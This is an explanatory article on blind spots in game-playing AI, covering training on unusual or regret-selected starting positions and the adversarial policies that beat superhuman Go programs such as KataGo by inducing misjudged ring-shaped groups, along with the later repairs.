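On a puzzle, each player in the team runs its own search and proposes a move. The most generous scoring method counts a puzzle as solved if any player gets it right. This method can't select a move in a real game, because picking the right player requires already knowing the answer. A practical method picks a player using the search statistics, for example the one whose best move has the highest value after a deduction for uncertainty.

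The main test used the full training configuration and 100 million simulations per position, the most that fitted in memory. The team solved more than twice as many Challenge puzzles as AlphaZero and 30 of the 53 Penrose puzzles (56.6%), including both of Penrose's own. In the earlier experiment, AlphaZero solved only 2 of the Penrose puzzles before practice, but it had less training and a hundredth of the search. A program that answered "draw" every time would get 46 right.

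Diversity accounts for only part of the improvement. In results averaged over repeated evaluations, the any-player score was about 11 percentage points higher than player 0's on the Challenge set and 4 points higher on the Penrose set. When the team had to choose a player without knowing the answer, it did no better than player 0 on the Challenge set and scored 0.6 points lower on the Penrose set, a difference within the statistical error. If these figures describe the same programs as the 56.6%, player 0 alone solved about half of the Penrose set, and most of the improvement came from longer training and deeper search.

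The choice did help elsewhere, adding about 9 points on the Hard Talkchess collection. On puzzles from the website Lichess, teams of different players also did better than the best player searching the same puzzle several times, at every team size tested. Separate AlphaZero training runs complemented one another too, but three runs need three times the computation of one, while the ten-player team played the same total number of games as one AlphaZero.

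In ordinary chess, the team and AlphaZero played from 74 openings chosen to favour one side, taking each colour in turn and using 400 simulations a move. Player 0 scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, or about 50 Elo. The researchers chose using results from hundreds of other games in the same opening against the same opponent. The extra 20 Elo shows that the players have different strengths, but a team facing a new opponent or opening would not have those results.

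Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist at DoorDash, told Quanta Magazine that a diverse team was unlikely to solve the generalisation problem completely. A team makes it more likely that the program has already seen something similar to a new position, but a rare shape that none of its players ever builds will still be unfamiliar to all of them.

### Newer programs and newer puzzles

A later version of Leela correctly evaluated a fortress that arose in a real game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer tournament in which Leela built the fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. A somewhat larger network of the same type gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish rated its position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, although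 a score above +3 is normally a near-certain win.

Hand-written scoring rules can't explain that error. Stockfish replaced them with a small neural network as its main evaluation in 2020, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Leela's success shows that a learned network can recognise at least some fortresses. But this is one example, chosen to illustrate the network's style, and doesn't show how often the network would be right about unfamiliar fortresses.

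Broader tests give mixed results. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network with 270 million parameters on positions very different from its training data. The network consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it adapted its basic strategy but was weaker than programs that search explicitly. Evidently, what the network has learned can still apply to a position that is far from the training data in one respect.

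Finding new puzzles is also getting easier. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a network that composes them. Training rewarded legal positions with one clearly best move that a deep engine search finds and a shallow one misses. The share of the network's positions that counted as counter-intuitive rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. Without a filter for variety, the network tended to repeat one high-reward puzzle.

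A generator like this could supply far more test positions than the 68 that Zahavy and colleagues collected, but its reward would exclude many of theirs. The generator gets no reward for a board with more pieces of any kind than a normal game starts with, which rules out Penrose's position with three black bishops. The reward also relies on Stockfish to identify the best move. If Stockfish rates every move in a fortress as losing, it fails to identify the one move that draws, and the generator gets no reward for the position.

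## Choosing unusual starting positions automatically

Hand-picked starting positions, like the chess puzzles and the variations of problem 120, cover only weaknesses that someone has already noticed. A program can also pick its own starting positions by rule. Some programs take random detours from ordinary games, and others search for the positions whose outcomes they predict worst.

### Random detours in KataGo's games

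Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes two ways in which KataGo branches off from its normal self-play games.

In 2.5% of positions, KataGo branches off to try an alternative move. It usually draws this move according to the policy's probabilities, but 25% of the time it flattens those probabilities first, and 5% of the time it picks any legal move at random. It then searches the new position and trains on the search's output. Because it doesn't play the branch to the end, it uses the search's estimate as the value target instead of the game's final result. After each move, the branch has a 25% chance of continuing for another. This gives the network a little practice at refuting bad moves.

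In 5% of games, KataGo branches off from the original game, on average after about nine moves on a full-sized board. It picks between 3 and 10 moves at random, evaluates each once with the network and plays the best. It then adjusts komi to offset any harm from that move and finishes the game normally, so the training data also includes unusual openings. Positions from before the branch keep the result of the original game, so a bad experimental move does not distort their value targets.

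Neither kind of branch strays far from ordinary play. A large, strange shape might need roughly 20 moves, and a short branch has about one chance in 275 billion of lasting that long. In a long branch, both players return to moves the network rates highly after a single odd one. KataGo's training included these branches by early 2019, but Wu still had to train it separately on problem 120, and it still misjudged ring-shaped groups.

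### Restarting from an archive

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes Go-Exploit, a method that starts most self-play games from an archive of earlier positions. Each game begins from the normal starting position with probability λ, and otherwise from a position drawn uniformly from the archive. It then proceeds as in AlphaZero. The best values of λ were 0.1 or less, so at least 90% of games began from the archive.

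One version of Go-Exploit archives positions that occurred in games. The other archives positions that the search examined, including ones the program then avoided.

Starting games partway through makes them shorter, which helps the value network. Every position in a game is labelled with the same final result, so a 55-move game supplies 55 policy targets but only one independent piece of evidence about who wins. Each learning step used 4,096 new positions. In 9x9 Go, these came from about 75 finished games for AlphaZero (roughly 55 moves each) and at least 147 for Go-Exploit (roughly 28 moves each). In Connect Four, the number of finished games rose from 147 with AlphaZero to more than 323 with Go-Exploit.

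Trudeau and Bowling trained each program 30 times and measured its progress by playing it against a conventional search program. Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero in both Connect Four and 9x9 Go. In direct matches in 9x9 Go, its four variants scored 75% to 80% against AlphaZero after 300 learning steps and 64% to 67% after 900. By then AlphaZero did almost as well as Go-Exploit against the conventional program. In Connect Four, Go-Exploit scored 59% to 64% against AlphaZero at the end of training. Adding KataGo's branches and varied openings to AlphaZero also helped in Connect Four, but much less than Go-Exploit did.

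Go-Exploit's value estimates had lower error than AlphaZero's even in games from the normal starting position, where all of AlphaZero's training games began. In 9x9 Go, the mean squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for Go-Exploit, although each program was predicting its own games.

Drawing uniformly from the archive does little for rare shapes, however. The shape from the earlier example turns up in one game in 100,000 and in about two of every million positions, both in play and in the archive. Go-Exploit would start only about two games per million from it, while ordinary play already reaches it in ten per million.

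### Restarting from the worst predictions

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart games from positions where the program's evaluations differed most from the eventual result. They call this difference regret. For position sₜ in a game that ends at sₜ's later position s_T with result z, it is

R(sₜ) = 1/(T − t) · Σ (V(sᵢ) − z)²

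where the sum runs from i = t to the end of the game and V(sᵢ) is the search's value for the move it chose at sᵢ. Suppose a player has four moves' worth of evaluations left, 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.9, and then loses, so z = −1. The squared errors are 3.24, 2.56, 0.36 and 0.01, and the regret is their average, 1.54. Averaging favours mistakes that last for much of the game over ones that the program corrects on the next move.

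This formula needs a finished game, but the search also examines many positions that never occur in one. Tsai and colleagues therefore add two outputs to the network. One estimates regret directly. This is difficult because most positions have almost none, and the regret of the others tends to fall once the program practises them. The second output gives each position a score γ, which only has to put the positions in the right order. The scores become probabilities

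ρ(s) = exp(γₛ) / Σ exp(γₛ′)

and training minimises

L = −log Σ ρ(s) exp(R(s))

If two positions have regrets of 0 and 2, equal scores give a loss of −1.43. Moving all the probability to the second position lowers the loss to −2, so training raises the scores of high-regret positions.

In the main experiments, self-play then works as follows:

1. Half the games begin from the empty board. The others begin from a buffer of up to 100 positions, with each position's chance proportional to R¹⁰.
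2. The program plays the game normally, and the network scores every position in the game and in its search trees.
3. The program selects the position with the highest score. If the position occurred in the game, the program calculates its regret from the result. If it occurred only in a search tree, the network estimates the regret.
4. The selected position enters the buffer if there is room, or if its regret is higher than the lowest one there, in which case it replaces that position.
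5. If the game began from the buffer, the program replaces the starting position's regret with the average of the old and new values.

The tenth power makes the choice selective. A position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to be chosen. If a position's regret was 1.0 and the next game gives 0.1, the stored value drops to 0.55, and the position's chance of being chosen, relative to the others, falls by a factor of about 400. The program can therefore work intensively on one mistake and then move on.

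Tsai and colleagues compared their method with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit in 9x9 Go, 10x10 Othello and 11x11 Hex, where players race to connect opposite sides of the board. All three methods used small networks and the same number of training positions. Their method took about 25% longer per round of training, but only 3% longer with a larger network. The table gives its final Elo lead and then each method's win rate against established programs.

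| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero's win rate | Go-Exploit's win rate | Regret-guided win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 Go | 76 | 96 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10x10 Othello | 70 | 50 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11x11 Hex | 84 | 122 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The average lead was 77 Elo over AlphaZero and 89 over Go-Exploit, based on games against an earlier version of AlphaZero. The size of the lead depends on the opponent, though. In Hex, the lead over Go-Exploit falls from 122 points to about 37 when calculated from the two programs' win rates against the outside program MoHex, and the margins of error of those win rates overlap.

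The method also improved a program that was already strong. A larger 9x9 Go network, trained with AlphaZero's method for about 1,060 GPU-hours, won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. After 40 more rounds of training with regret-guided restarts, it won 78.2%. Its win rate did not change meaningfully with ordinary AlphaZero training (70.2%) or Go-Exploit (69.2%). Tsai and colleagues suggest that uniform restarts help early, when the program misjudges many positions, and lose their value as mistakes become rare.

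In one position from the buffer, White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones without losing its own. White's win rate from this position against an AlphaZero opponent rose from 47% to more than 90% within a few rounds. In a second position with the same structure, it rose from 47% to 85%. This is some evidence that the program learned more than how to play one position, but it is a single example, and the paper does not rule out that similar positions also appeared in training.

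Across the whole buffer in 9x9 Go, average regret fell from 0.655 when positions entered to 0.296 just before they left. It fell less in Othello (from 0.828 to 0.638) and Hex (from 0.848 to 0.657). Some of this decline would happen without any learning, because regret varies from game to game, and a position that enters the buffer because of one unusually bad prediction will probably have lower regret the next time.

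### Average strength and rare positions

Researchers need to test unfamiliar positions directly to find out whether varied starts help with them. A gain of 77 Elo does not show this, because average results can improve while rare blind spots remain.

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) did this in a game with only 49 starting positions. Two players take turns on a 7x7 grid with one blocked square, the brick, and try to line up four pieces. If the board fills up, the second player wins. The first player can force a win wherever the brick is, so if the program moves first and loses, it has made a mistake.

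Tan and Motani trained one AlphaZero agent with the brick always in the centre, on D4. A second agent trained with the brick on D3 or D4 at random, and a third with it on C3, D3 or D4. For every possible brick square, each agent then played ten games as first player against an opponent that looked two moves ahead and scored positions with hand-written rules. This opponent had won all 490 games it played as first player, so Tan and Motani used it as a stand-in for a perfect player.

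| Brick squares in training | Wins with 100 look-ahead steps | Wins with 1,000 look-ahead steps |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| D3 and D4 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3 and D4 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

In a separate test, the first agent won all 100 games with the brick on D4, even without search. With the brick on E5, it lost all 100, even with 1,000 look-ahead steps. An agent trained with the brick on one more square won all 100 games on E5. Tan and Motani suggest that the first agent had memorised a fixed position, while the others began to learn what a brick does. The first agent had trained with the brick in only one place, so its training gave it no way to separate the brick's effect from the rest of the board.

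Ten games on the same square can be nearly identical, so the scores represent closer to 49 independent results than 490. The improvement is still large. But Tan and Motani knew in advance that the brick's position would change, so they could test every case. Nobody has a complete list of the rare shapes in Go to test in the same way.

A rule based on the program's own errors is meant to work without such a list, but it can only choose among positions that the program plays or searches. It can also miss a position that the program consistently misjudges. When both players wrongly rate a doomed group as safe, the group survives and its owner wins. If the owner's value was 0.8, the squared error is only (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, whereas it would have been 3.24 if the opponent had captured the group and won. An evenly balanced position with a value of 0 produces a squared error of 1 whoever wins. Choosing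 positions by regret can therefore send the program back to positions it is rightly unsure about while missing one it is confidently wrong about.

Comparing the network with its own search avoids relying on the game's result, but it has a similar weakness. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, starts about half of a chess program's games from an archive that favours positions where the search most changed the network's value. Each restarted game tries a move that was not played in the original game. A position gets no priority if the network and the search make the same mistake about it. The archive also excludes positions that the search values above 0.8 or below −0.8, which count as decided, so it would leave out a fortress that the search wrongly considers a certain win. Braun did not measure how much the restarts contributed to the program's strength.

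None of these studies trained an adversary against the finished program, so they don't show whether it would withstand a fresh attack. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, using card games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They made the games harder to learn by requiring players to walk across a grid to a particular square before each move. Some practice games began from positions in 1,000 recorded games, in which the players navigated the grid correctly but chose their strategy at random.

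In the hardest version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful, and its exploitability stayed near 6 on that game's scoring scale. When training started from positions in recorded games, exploitability kept falling. Restarts can therefore improve worst-case play, at least when the main obstacle is reaching the important positions. However, the recorded games already covered the strategic choices, and a developer looking for an unknown blind spot lacks games with that coverage.

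Starting from recorded positions also hurt training in a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to expose the risk. One player has to guess the other's hidden choice, and the recorded positions contain each choice equally often, regardless of how often a good player would make it. When every practice game began from these positions, the program learned the wrong odds and its exploitability stayed above 0.7, compared with almost zero for ordinary self-play. Starting half the games normally, and telling the network which kind of start each game had, largely fixed the problem. This bias cannot arise in Go or chess, where both players see the whole board.

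## The ring-shaped groups that superhuman Go programs misjudge

The methods in the last section choose among positions that self-play already reaches. An adversary trained only to beat one opponent can reach others, because it has no reason to play sensible Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that plays like a beginner but wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then captures it.

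### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues train the adversary by a method they call victim-play. In every game, it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary trains only on positions from its own turns, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also queries KataGo's network during its tree search. It explores its own moves in the usual way, but on KataGo's turns it draws the reply from KataGo's policy. A self-play program can predict both players' moves with its own policy because both players are the same program, but an adversary that did this would prepare for replies that KataGo never makes.

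For example, suppose a move is worth +0.8 to the adversary if KataGo ignores it and −0.9 if KataGo answers correctly. An ordinary search rejects the move because it assumes KataGo will answer correctly. But if KataGo's policy has a 90% probability of playing elsewhere, the move's average value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.63, so it looks excellent.

This search predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no searching of its own. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The faster version was accurate enough for the main results.

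The adversary's network starts with random parameters, so at first it loses almost every game. It can still learn from those losses, because KataGo's training method also makes the network predict things like which player will own each point on the board. The opponents also get harder in stages. The adversary first faces an early KataGo network that does no search. Once it wins more than half its games, it moves on to a later network. After eleven networks, it keeps playing the strongest one, which is given increasing numbers of search visits, up to 131,072 a move.

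### An exploit that a hand-written rule could stop

The first adversary won with a cruder trick. It secured one corner and left some stray stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But the computer rules used in these games count an empty area only if it borders stones of a single colour, so the stray stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

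Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, and KataGo had trained on the rules they used more than on any others. Both facts count against some people's suspicion that KataGo was just following human custom.

The adversary using this trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary could not beat KataGo when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits.

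Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 2,048 visits each, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, a difference of about 27 Elo.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a seki, or standoff, the best move may be to pass, but the patched program sometimes had to play a losing move instead. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions repeatedly, but it lost to the unpatched program.

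### The attack on ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues then ran victim-play from scratch against the patched KataGo. This produced the adversary that attacks rings. It used 600 visits a move in these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | No | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
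| 1 million | No | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million | No | 36 of 50 (72%) |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman above about 128 visits, so it was well past that level in every match with search. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. The unpatched program lost at least as often as the patched one, so the patch did not cause the weakness.

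At 4,096 visits, the unpatched KataGo's average result was 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946, so its exploitability was at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. After more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, it had a rank of around 17 kyu, which is a beginner's rank. Amateurs can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals. This would not happen if the attacker had simply trained a better Go program.

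Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, mostly because a victim with many visits is slow to play against. An earlier version of the adversary had used only 4.7% and already won 64.6% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. An attacker therefore needs at most 4.7% of KataGo's training computation to reach that win rate.

Before rings became its usual target, the adversary used a different attack. About 40% of the way through training, it was beating a KataGo that played without search by surrounding a large group that was short of liberties and leaving many single stones in atari around it. KataGo misjudged how close the group was to running out of liberties. This attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary switched mostly to rings soon afterwards, but it needed nearly as much training again before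 it could reliably beat a KataGo that searched. By then it had learned to induce the decisive mistake several moves before the capture, which makes the danger harder for a search to find.

### One game, from the first move to the capture

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits.

1. The adversary opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
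2. At move 20, the adversary starts building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges, so KataGo gains control of the centre.
3. At move 74, the adversary begins using the dead-looking stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the upper left. Over more than a hundred moves, those black stones become an isolated group that loops around and connects to itself.
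4. Until move 189, KataGo can save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. It never plays that move.
5. White's move 189 removes the last escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black can no longer save the ring or make up for its loss.

Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. This is a clear failure by the criterion of human robustness, because a person choosing the move in KataGo's place would get a far better result.

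In games the adversary wins, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture.

The strategy gives up most of the board, so the final score depends on whether the capture succeeds. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The strategy also needs space and wins only on boards of at least 12x12.

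Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo rescue it, sometimes because the adversary's search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones. That could mean KataGo had detected the danger, but its moves were also typical of a player finishing a game that it is winning easily.

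### The same attack on other programs, and by hand

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so a few wins are remarkable for an adversary that plays at a beginner's level. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict every reply.

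People can adapt the strategy better than the adversary can. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. The attacker builds a group that KataGo will surround, surrounds the resulting ring from outside, and closes off the ring's escape before KataGo defends. The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

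Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits a move, and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest KataGo bot available on KGS. He also beat that bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A professional with a nine-stone handicap would beat practically any opponent. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games, according to the project's page *Human games*. This suggests that the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero more because it specialised in KataGo than because Leela Zero resisted the attack, although Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits in those games.

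Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described what sounds like the same trick in an August 2026 livestream, though he did not mention rings. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people can now beat the strongest programs, even with a nine-stone handicap, by pretending to be hopeless and playing messy moves that the program follows until it loses. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test his claim.

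### What happens when the ring is broken

To check that the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. They broke the ring by recolouring one stone or two adjacent ones, or by moving a stone one point. They chose changes that kept the best moves and the safety of every group the same, and that altered the score by at most a point. In two of the pairs the ring was doomed, and many KataGo networks evaluated the complete and broken versions very differently.

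Wu drew a similar comparison in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. Another user had asked whether KataGo might be mistaking the inside of the ring for an eye and overlooking the enemy group there. Wu replied with three positions in which one group surrounds another. KataGo has trouble only with the one where the surrounding group links back to itself. If it were mistaking the inside for an eye, it should fail in the other two as well.

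Wang and colleagues then compared how KataGo's network processes complete and broken rings. The network has about 40 layers, and each layer of this version produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number (an activation) for each point on the board. The activations for the two kinds of ring were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly over the whole board, even though the positions differed by only a stone or two.

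The same channels stood out for a position that Wang and colleagues built by hand and for one from a real game. The difference was fainter in a third pair, where the ring was safe. In a control pair, the ring was broken in both positions and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. The channels showed nothing unusual there, so they were not just reacting to any small change.

In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same ring position to the original network and to a later one that had trained on some rings. The two networks differed most in the same channels at layer 26, and the difference resembled the effect of breaking the ring. However, the networks had begun to diverge several layers earlier, especially from about layer 21, so the channels at layer 26 may be passing on an error that starts elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggested altering these channels directly but did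 not report trying it, so nobody knows whether that would correct the evaluation.

### Wu's double-counting hypothesis

These comparisons show that KataGo responds to whether the ring is closed, but they don't explain why. Wu gave a slightly simplified explanation in another forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks the network learns to do something like walking along the group from any stone in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches each end. If the total is high enough, the network rates the group as safe.

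An ordinary group has ends, so the walk counts everything once, but in a large ring it keeps going round and counts the same eyes and liberties again. Wu says the network handles small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, well.

An invented example shows how this could lose a game. A black ring with six liberties is in a capturing race with a white group that has nine. Neither has an eye, they share no liberties, and Black can survive only by capturing the white group. Black moves first, but needs nine moves to capture the white group, while White needs only six to capture the ring. White therefore wins the race with three liberties left.

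Now suppose the network counts liberties around the ring once in each direction. It counts the same 6 liberties twice, for a total of 12. With 12 liberties against 9, Black would win the race even after playing elsewhere three times. If the ring were broken at one point, the count in each direction would stop there. The network might count 4 liberties one way and 2 the other, for the correct total of 6.

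Double counting would be even more damaging with eyes. A program that counted a ring's single eye as two would judge the ring permanently safe and treat defending it as unnecessary, however tightly White surrounded it.

If the hypothesis is right, KataGo should also overrate a ring that belongs to its opponent and miss chances to kill it. A user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* pointed out games in which KataGo started a complicated ko or played elsewhere instead of simply killing the adversary's ring. Wu saw this as the same misjudgement with the colours reversed.

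KataGo's network does not have to work out every liberty count itself, because separate code supplies liberty counts as part of its input. But the network still has to judge eyes and how many moves a capture would actually take, so it could double count there. The numbers in the example only illustrate the error, and nobody has shown that the network computes such a total.

A more direct test would vary the number of liberties around a ring and check whether KataGo's evaluation changes as if it had counted each one twice. The altered positions and the activations don't test this, and they would look much the same if the network used some other rule that fails on rings. Wu later said on the podcast All Things Go, in a conversation Go Magic adapted as an article, that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. The affected programs all used convolutional networks, in which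 information mostly spreads between nearby points from one layer to the next, so they could plausibly learn to keep a running count along the group.

### Why ordinary games rarely punish the mistake

Wu estimates that the simple count works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Large rings are rare, and many that do appear are safe, so the network judges them correctly, though for the wrong reason.

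Part of the reason is that the usual rules of thumb about eyes can fail in a ring. An eye is false if the stones around it are not properly connected, because the opponent can threaten one part and force the owner to fill the eye. Wu said on the same podcast that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, though, the stones on either side of the eye are also connected the long way round. Two eyes that look false can then keep the whole group alive, in a shape that players call a two-headed dragon. This shape confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

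Self-play rarely corrects the mistake even when a large ring is in danger, because both players rate the ring as safe. Human games do not help much either. Wu found it hard to collect enough natural examples, even from professional play.

Yet he had noticed the problem a couple of years before the adversary existed, when he tried ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on cyclic groups and found that they had great trouble too. Nobody knew then that a player could force these positions in game after game. Enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

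The adversary's games also supplied the ring positions that had been hard to find. Wu added some of these positions to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues later trained new adversaries that still beat KataGo with rings.

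## Adding ring-shaped groups to KataGo's training games

In December 2022, Wu began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's main training run from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. When Go players online found other rings that fooled KataGo, its developers added those too, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent, according to Tseng and colleagues.

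These games started from seeded positions, like the ones for problem 120. The attack was already under way, so the search had fewer moves to look through before it reached the capture, and the result could then correct the network's value estimate.

### How many ring games KataGo played

A share of 0.08% is one game in 1,250. Tseng and colleagues list how many rows of data each network had trained on, which allows a rough estimate of the number of games. The estimates below assume about 50 rows a game, the average for the whole run. The last column uses 0.3% as an example of "a few tenths of a percent".

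| Network | New rows since the last network without ring training | Games | Ring games at 0.08% | Ring games at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 266 million | 5.3 million | 4,300 | 16,000 |
| December 2023 | 872 million | 17 million | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| May 2024 | 1.26 billion | 25 million | 20,000 | 76,000 |

By the default formula, KataGo's training window held about 82 million rows in December 2023, or 1.6 million games. Between 1,300 and 5,000 of those games would have started from a position with a ring-shaped group.

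Rings were also a small part of the custom positions used in KataGo's training. About 14% of its self-play games began from custom positions, including difficult openings such as the flying dagger. For problem 120, Wu had started 70% of the games from a single position, but he was training a specialist for a week, while the main run has to produce a network that is good at everything.

### What the repair achieved

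The original adversary had won all 1,048 of its games against an earlier KataGo network playing without search. The project's page *Early adversarial training* reports that by May 2023, after five months of ring games, KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the same adversary, again without search. Since KataGo was not looking ahead in these games, the network's own judgement must have improved.

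Later networks no longer lost any games to this adversary in tests by Tseng and colleagues. The adversary does not replay the hand-written positions, so KataGo must have learned something that also applies to similar rings. Practicing puzzles similarly helped AlphaZero with unseen variations of the same puzzle.

The repaired networks also remained very strong in normal games. Tseng and colleagues put the December 2023 network at 3951 and the May 2024 network at 3967 on the goratings.org scale, both with 64 visits a move. The highest rating any person had reached on that scale was 3877. Nobody trained a matching network without the ring games, so a small loss of strength could have gone unnoticed.

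### New ring attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the May 2023 network by training their original adversary further against it. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo had 4,096 visits a move, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when it had 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues kept training that adversary, switching to newer KataGo networks as they came out between August and December 2023, and called the result the continuous adversary. Against the December 2023 network, it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It nearly always built the same pattern of stones inside the ring, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's training had closed off other versions of the attack.

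In one game from the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo had 65,536 visits a move, a thousand times the search it needs for superhuman play. The adversary built a group in the centre, and by move 98 KataGo had loosely surrounded it with a ring of stones. KataGo's last chance to save the ring was move 210, when it could have connected to safety, but it missed the coming capture and played elsewhere. The adversary took the connecting point, captured the ring by move 217, and won by 128.5 points.

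In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to the training data. This worked faster than the original repair. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, again starting from the one that had attacked the May 2023 network. They named it the big adversary because it makes KataGo build larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024 visits. They stopped training it while its win rate was still rising, because training against a victim that searches so much had come to require a lot of compute.

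| KataGo network | Ring attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
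| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

The success rate of the newest attack at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75%, even as KataGo trained on more ring-shaped groups. This doesn't mean the training made KataGo worse, because each adversary built on earlier ones, the adversaries had different amounts of training, and the May 2023 network had a different design from the later two. The repair did make search more useful. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the unrepaired network even at 10 million visits, while the success rate of the best attack on the May 2024 network fell to 56% at 65,536 visits.

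The latest network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks of a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because that would have required updating their modified version of KataGo. Their results therefore don't show how the networks of 2025 and 2026 would do against such attacks.

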